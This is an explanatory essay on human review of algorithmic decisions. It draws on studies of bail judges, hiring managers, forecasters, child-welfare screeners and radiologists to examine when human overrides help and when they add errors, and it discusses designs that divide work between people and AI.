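| Trusting | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 902 |
| Suspicious | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 860 |
| Trusting but better informed | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 932 |

The suspicious reviewer catches more of the model's mistakes than the trusting one, but she also reverses many more correct outputs because she acts on weaker doubts. A warning about automation bias could turn the trusting reviewer into the suspicious one, while better information could turn her into the fourth reviewer.

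Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on automated systems and sometimes too little. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person.

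### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what managers did after 15 companies introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test was introduced at 131 locations at different times, so they could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still overrule the test, and the researchers counted how often they hired a lower-scoring applicant when a higher-scoring one was available. Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner.

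Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes. Where the researchers could measure hourly output, they found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for leaving sooner by working faster, as they might have if managers had been choosing speed over retention. Managers weren't randomly assigned to follow or overrule the test, so other differences between them could explain some of the result. The study also compares managers by how often they made exceptions, so it doesn't show that every exception was bad.

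*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared individual bail judges with an algorithm that recommended whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw its recommendations and could overrule them. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, they overruled 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk defendants.

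The judges might have overruled so many recommendations to detain only because they tolerated more risk than the algorithm's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore separated each judge's willingness to release people from her skill at choosing whom to release, by comparing her results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Their methods allowed for the missing outcomes of people who stayed in jail. 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases at random.

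The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Judges had information that the algorithm ignored, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. The better judges seem to have made more use of this relevant information and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. A further clue reported in *Man and machine* is that adding the information to a statistical model made it better at predicting the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, but worse at predicting those of the others.

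Judges may also depart from a sentencing algorithm's advice for reasons that have little to do with risk. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, summarised in *Man and machine*, found that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges would do so. Black offenders received longer sentences. An average judge's override is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm missed something, although an override by one of the best judges is much stronger evidence.

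### Forecasters, child-welfare screeners and radiologists

Overrides have done better in business forecasting. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies, where staff adjusted figures produced by a statistical program. In three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. A planner who knows that a supermarket will promote a product next month has good reason to make a large change, whereas one who moves a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,020 probably has no such information. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

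A fault in a child-welfare system provided an unplanned test of whether people notice wrong outputs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. Software gives each case a risk score, but for a time it calculated some of the inputs wrongly. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

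The staff could override faulty scores without knowing about the fault, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up other records. Their overrides prevented some of these scores from determining what happened to a family. The study doesn't establish that the staff would have improved on a properly working system, and the faulty scores weren't randomly assigned.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with AI predictions and sometimes with the patient's medical history. The medical history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions brought no improvement on average, because they helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The radiologists had less independent information than the child-welfare staff, since the AI's predictions were based on the same image they saw, whereas the child-welfare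 software did not have access to the phone call that staff had heard.

### What the average hides

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

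An AI system can improve people's decisions even when people using it do worse than the system would alone. This happens if, for example, doctors are right 70% of the time, the system 80% and doctors using the system 77%. The combination tended to outperform both people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

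The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options. Gains were more evident when people created something, such as text or an image. The losses are therefore most relevant to someone who must accept or reject a recommendation. But many of the experiments used volunteers with no special expertise, and most of the AI systems were older than today's, so the average is weak evidence about any particular profession in 2026.

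### Trials since 2025

The newer evidence includes both laboratory experiments and larger trials in real workplaces. *Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI and judges, reports that algorithmic advice had only modest effects in the laboratory. In one 2019 experiment, people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm. In a field trial, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a points system for predicting misconduct before trial, 70% of the time.

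A 2025 analysis examined the randomised trial of that system in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the case number determined whether the judge saw the system's recommendation. Seeing it didn't make decisions about cash bail any more accurate, which fits the earlier results, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. A court therefore can't assume that its own judges will do worse than a different algorithm just because most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than theirs.

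Results have been more encouraging in medical trials of systems that do more than show everyone a recommendation. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast screening with ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. In results published in 2025, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In 2026 the researchers reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, which showed that the new procedure was no worse on this measure.

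Another trial covered almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI gave some clinicians a program that checked their notes as they worked and interrupted them only when it detected a possible serious problem. OpenAI supplied the model and had a commercial interest in the result. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes.

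Both trials show that people working with AI can improve on ordinary practice outside the laboratory. This changes the earlier picture of disappointing results from combining people and AI, at least for carefully designed medical systems. Neither trial tested the AI alone, so they do not show that the human contribution was necessary.

Other recent studies also show the danger of relying too much on AI. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given error-free advice from a language model scored 85%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. A before-and-after study of Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to override it. Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before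 their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22% of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop.

### What moves people from one mistake to the other

People may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In Kentucky, bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. The economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. If judges had used the algorithm only to learn about risk, adding a recommendation based on the same prediction should have made little difference. Albright attributes the effect to judges' reduced liability for mistakes. If a defendant commits a crime after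 being released, the judge can point out that she followed the system's advice.

The same motive can push judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more closely seems to have protected the judges without making the public much safer.

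A bank that punishes officers only for overrides that go wrong should therefore expect them to accept too many wrong outputs. If it praises them for independence, they may override more correct ones. Neither incentive gives an officer new information about the applicant. The child-welfare staff did have new information about their cases, as did forecasters who knew about a promotion.

Someone who has just seen a system fail may distrust its next output even if that output is right, as in Dietvorst's experiments. After a system has worked well for months, people may trust it too much, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 500 files has little reason to read the next one closely.

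### Does the expert know something the model doesn't?

Before giving people the power to override a model, an organisation can test whether they have any information to add. *Auditing for Human Expertise* developed such a test and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard points system, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return within 30 days of being sent home.

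| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing care who are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors made fewer correct decisions than either rule, mostly because they admitted many patients who could have gone home. To find out whether the doctors still knew something beyond the nine facts, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. In 42 of those 44, they admitted the one who needed it.

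If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their choice within each of these pairs would have been a coin toss, and they would have been right in about 22 of the 44. They were right in 42, a result that chance would match less than once in ten billion attempts. They must have used other information, possibly including whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No algorithm restricted to the nine facts could have captured that information.

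*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, which looks for such information among cases that the models can't tell apart, also calculates how much it improves predictions. Wherever the expert's opinion predicts the outcome within a group of these cases, a simple formula based on her opinion will beat every available model in that group. The average squared error will fall by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$$

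apart from a small allowance for the imperfect grouping. Here *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction, and the covariance measures how far the two go together. Suppose that half of a group of similar-looking patients are ill, and that a physician calls half of them ill and is right about 70% of the group. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the error falls by 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. When the researchers tried the method on X-rays of possible collapsed lungs, they found that physicians could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and could identify this group in advance.

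However, extra information has practical value only if it can change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person is the average loss from keeping the model's decision after hearing what she knows. Calling the employer of the applicant at 14% can be worthwhile because good news would bring the estimate below the bank's 10% cutoff. For another applicant at 40%, enquiries might be equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 60%. The officer would learn a lot about him, but the enquiries would be worth nothing because the bank would refuse him either way.

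Shah and colleagues applied this to five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. They changed only how sure a doctor had to be before treating the patient.

| Treat if the chance of disease is above | Combinations where the radiologist could change any decision | Correlation between information added and value for the decision |
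|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25 of 25 | +0.48 |
| 1/6 | 25 of 25 | −0.05 |
| 5/6 | 7 of 25 | −0.11 |

The radiologists' knowledge was the same in every row. At the highest threshold, an average of 97% of the cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model had no estimated decision value. Sending reviewers the cases with the strongest disagreement could therefore waste their time. These calculations show what an ideal user could gain from the readings, and an actual reviewer who sees the model's output might gain less. A bank could also pass the emergency-room test and still find that its officers' overrides do harm, as most bail judges' overrides did.

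### Whether a reviewer excuses a bad system

A legal duty to provide human reviewers may do little more than reassure people if most reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones. The American scholar Ben Green argued this in 2022, after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect, and argued that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

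Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan. The experiments on automation bias support his first claim, and so does the bail study for most of its judges, though not for the best 10%. His second claim concerns how institutions behave, and studies of accuracy can't settle it. But SCHUFA's defence, that lenders made the real decisions, is a good example of the excuse he describes.

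The best reason to keep reviewers is that systems fail in ways their makers don't expect. Allegheny County's software had an unexpected fault, and staff reduced its effects before De-Arteaga and her colleagues had analysed it. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, no one at that stage could have stopped a wrong score from affecting a family.

People may also want a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. An applicant can explain to an officer that her income fell because of parental leave, and ask why the bank still refused her. When she contests a refusal under Article 22, she may give the officer a fact the model lacked. Reviews that applicants request are therefore more promising than an officer's routine approval of every score, though none of the field studies compared the two.

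Green doesn't argue that the algorithm should decide alone, so much of this is compatible with his view. The disagreement is sharpest when an agency has no evidence on whether reviewers help. Green would make the agency wait for that evidence, while a defender of reviewers might let it start with a person in charge and collect evidence while the system is in use. Waiting is safer when the system could do serious harm, as in child welfare, unless the existing procedure is worse. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers correct more mistakes than they add.

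### Designs with evidence behind them

Dividing the work between people and automated systems has the best support. In the Swedish trial, the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so they spent more of their time on the riskiest cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI predictions, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

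People may also do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's. The clinicians in Nairobi wrote their notes before the program commented on them, but the trial compared the whole program with ordinary care, so it doesn't show how much the order mattered. In a 2021 laboratory experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced people's reliance on wrong advice by, for example, making them decide before they saw the advice or wait to see it. Participants liked these arrangements least, which could make it hard for a busy office to keep them up.

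Restricting small changes is a cheaper option. Records of past adjustments to sales forecasts, rather than a trial, suggest that a company should discourage minor adjustments and ask for specific evidence before anyone raises a forecast. This advice would only partly suit a bank, because a loan officer usually has to approve or refuse a loan and can't make a small adjustment.

There is weaker evidence for the popular practice of having the AI explain its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI explained its answer or showed its confidence. An explanation can make a right answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong one more persuasive. Teaching people about automation bias isn't reliable either, since the physicians in Pakistan still showed the bias after taking a course on AI.

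The bail results suggest giving more discretion to people whose overrides have worked, but skill is hard to tell from luck. If 100 loan officers each make 20 overrides by tossing a coin, about six of them will be right at least 14 times. A bank that selected those six could expect their next overrides to be no better than anyone else's. It should therefore choose officers on one set of past cases and check them on another before giving them more discretion. To learn what its refusals cost, it would also have to lend to some applicants it would otherwise turn down.
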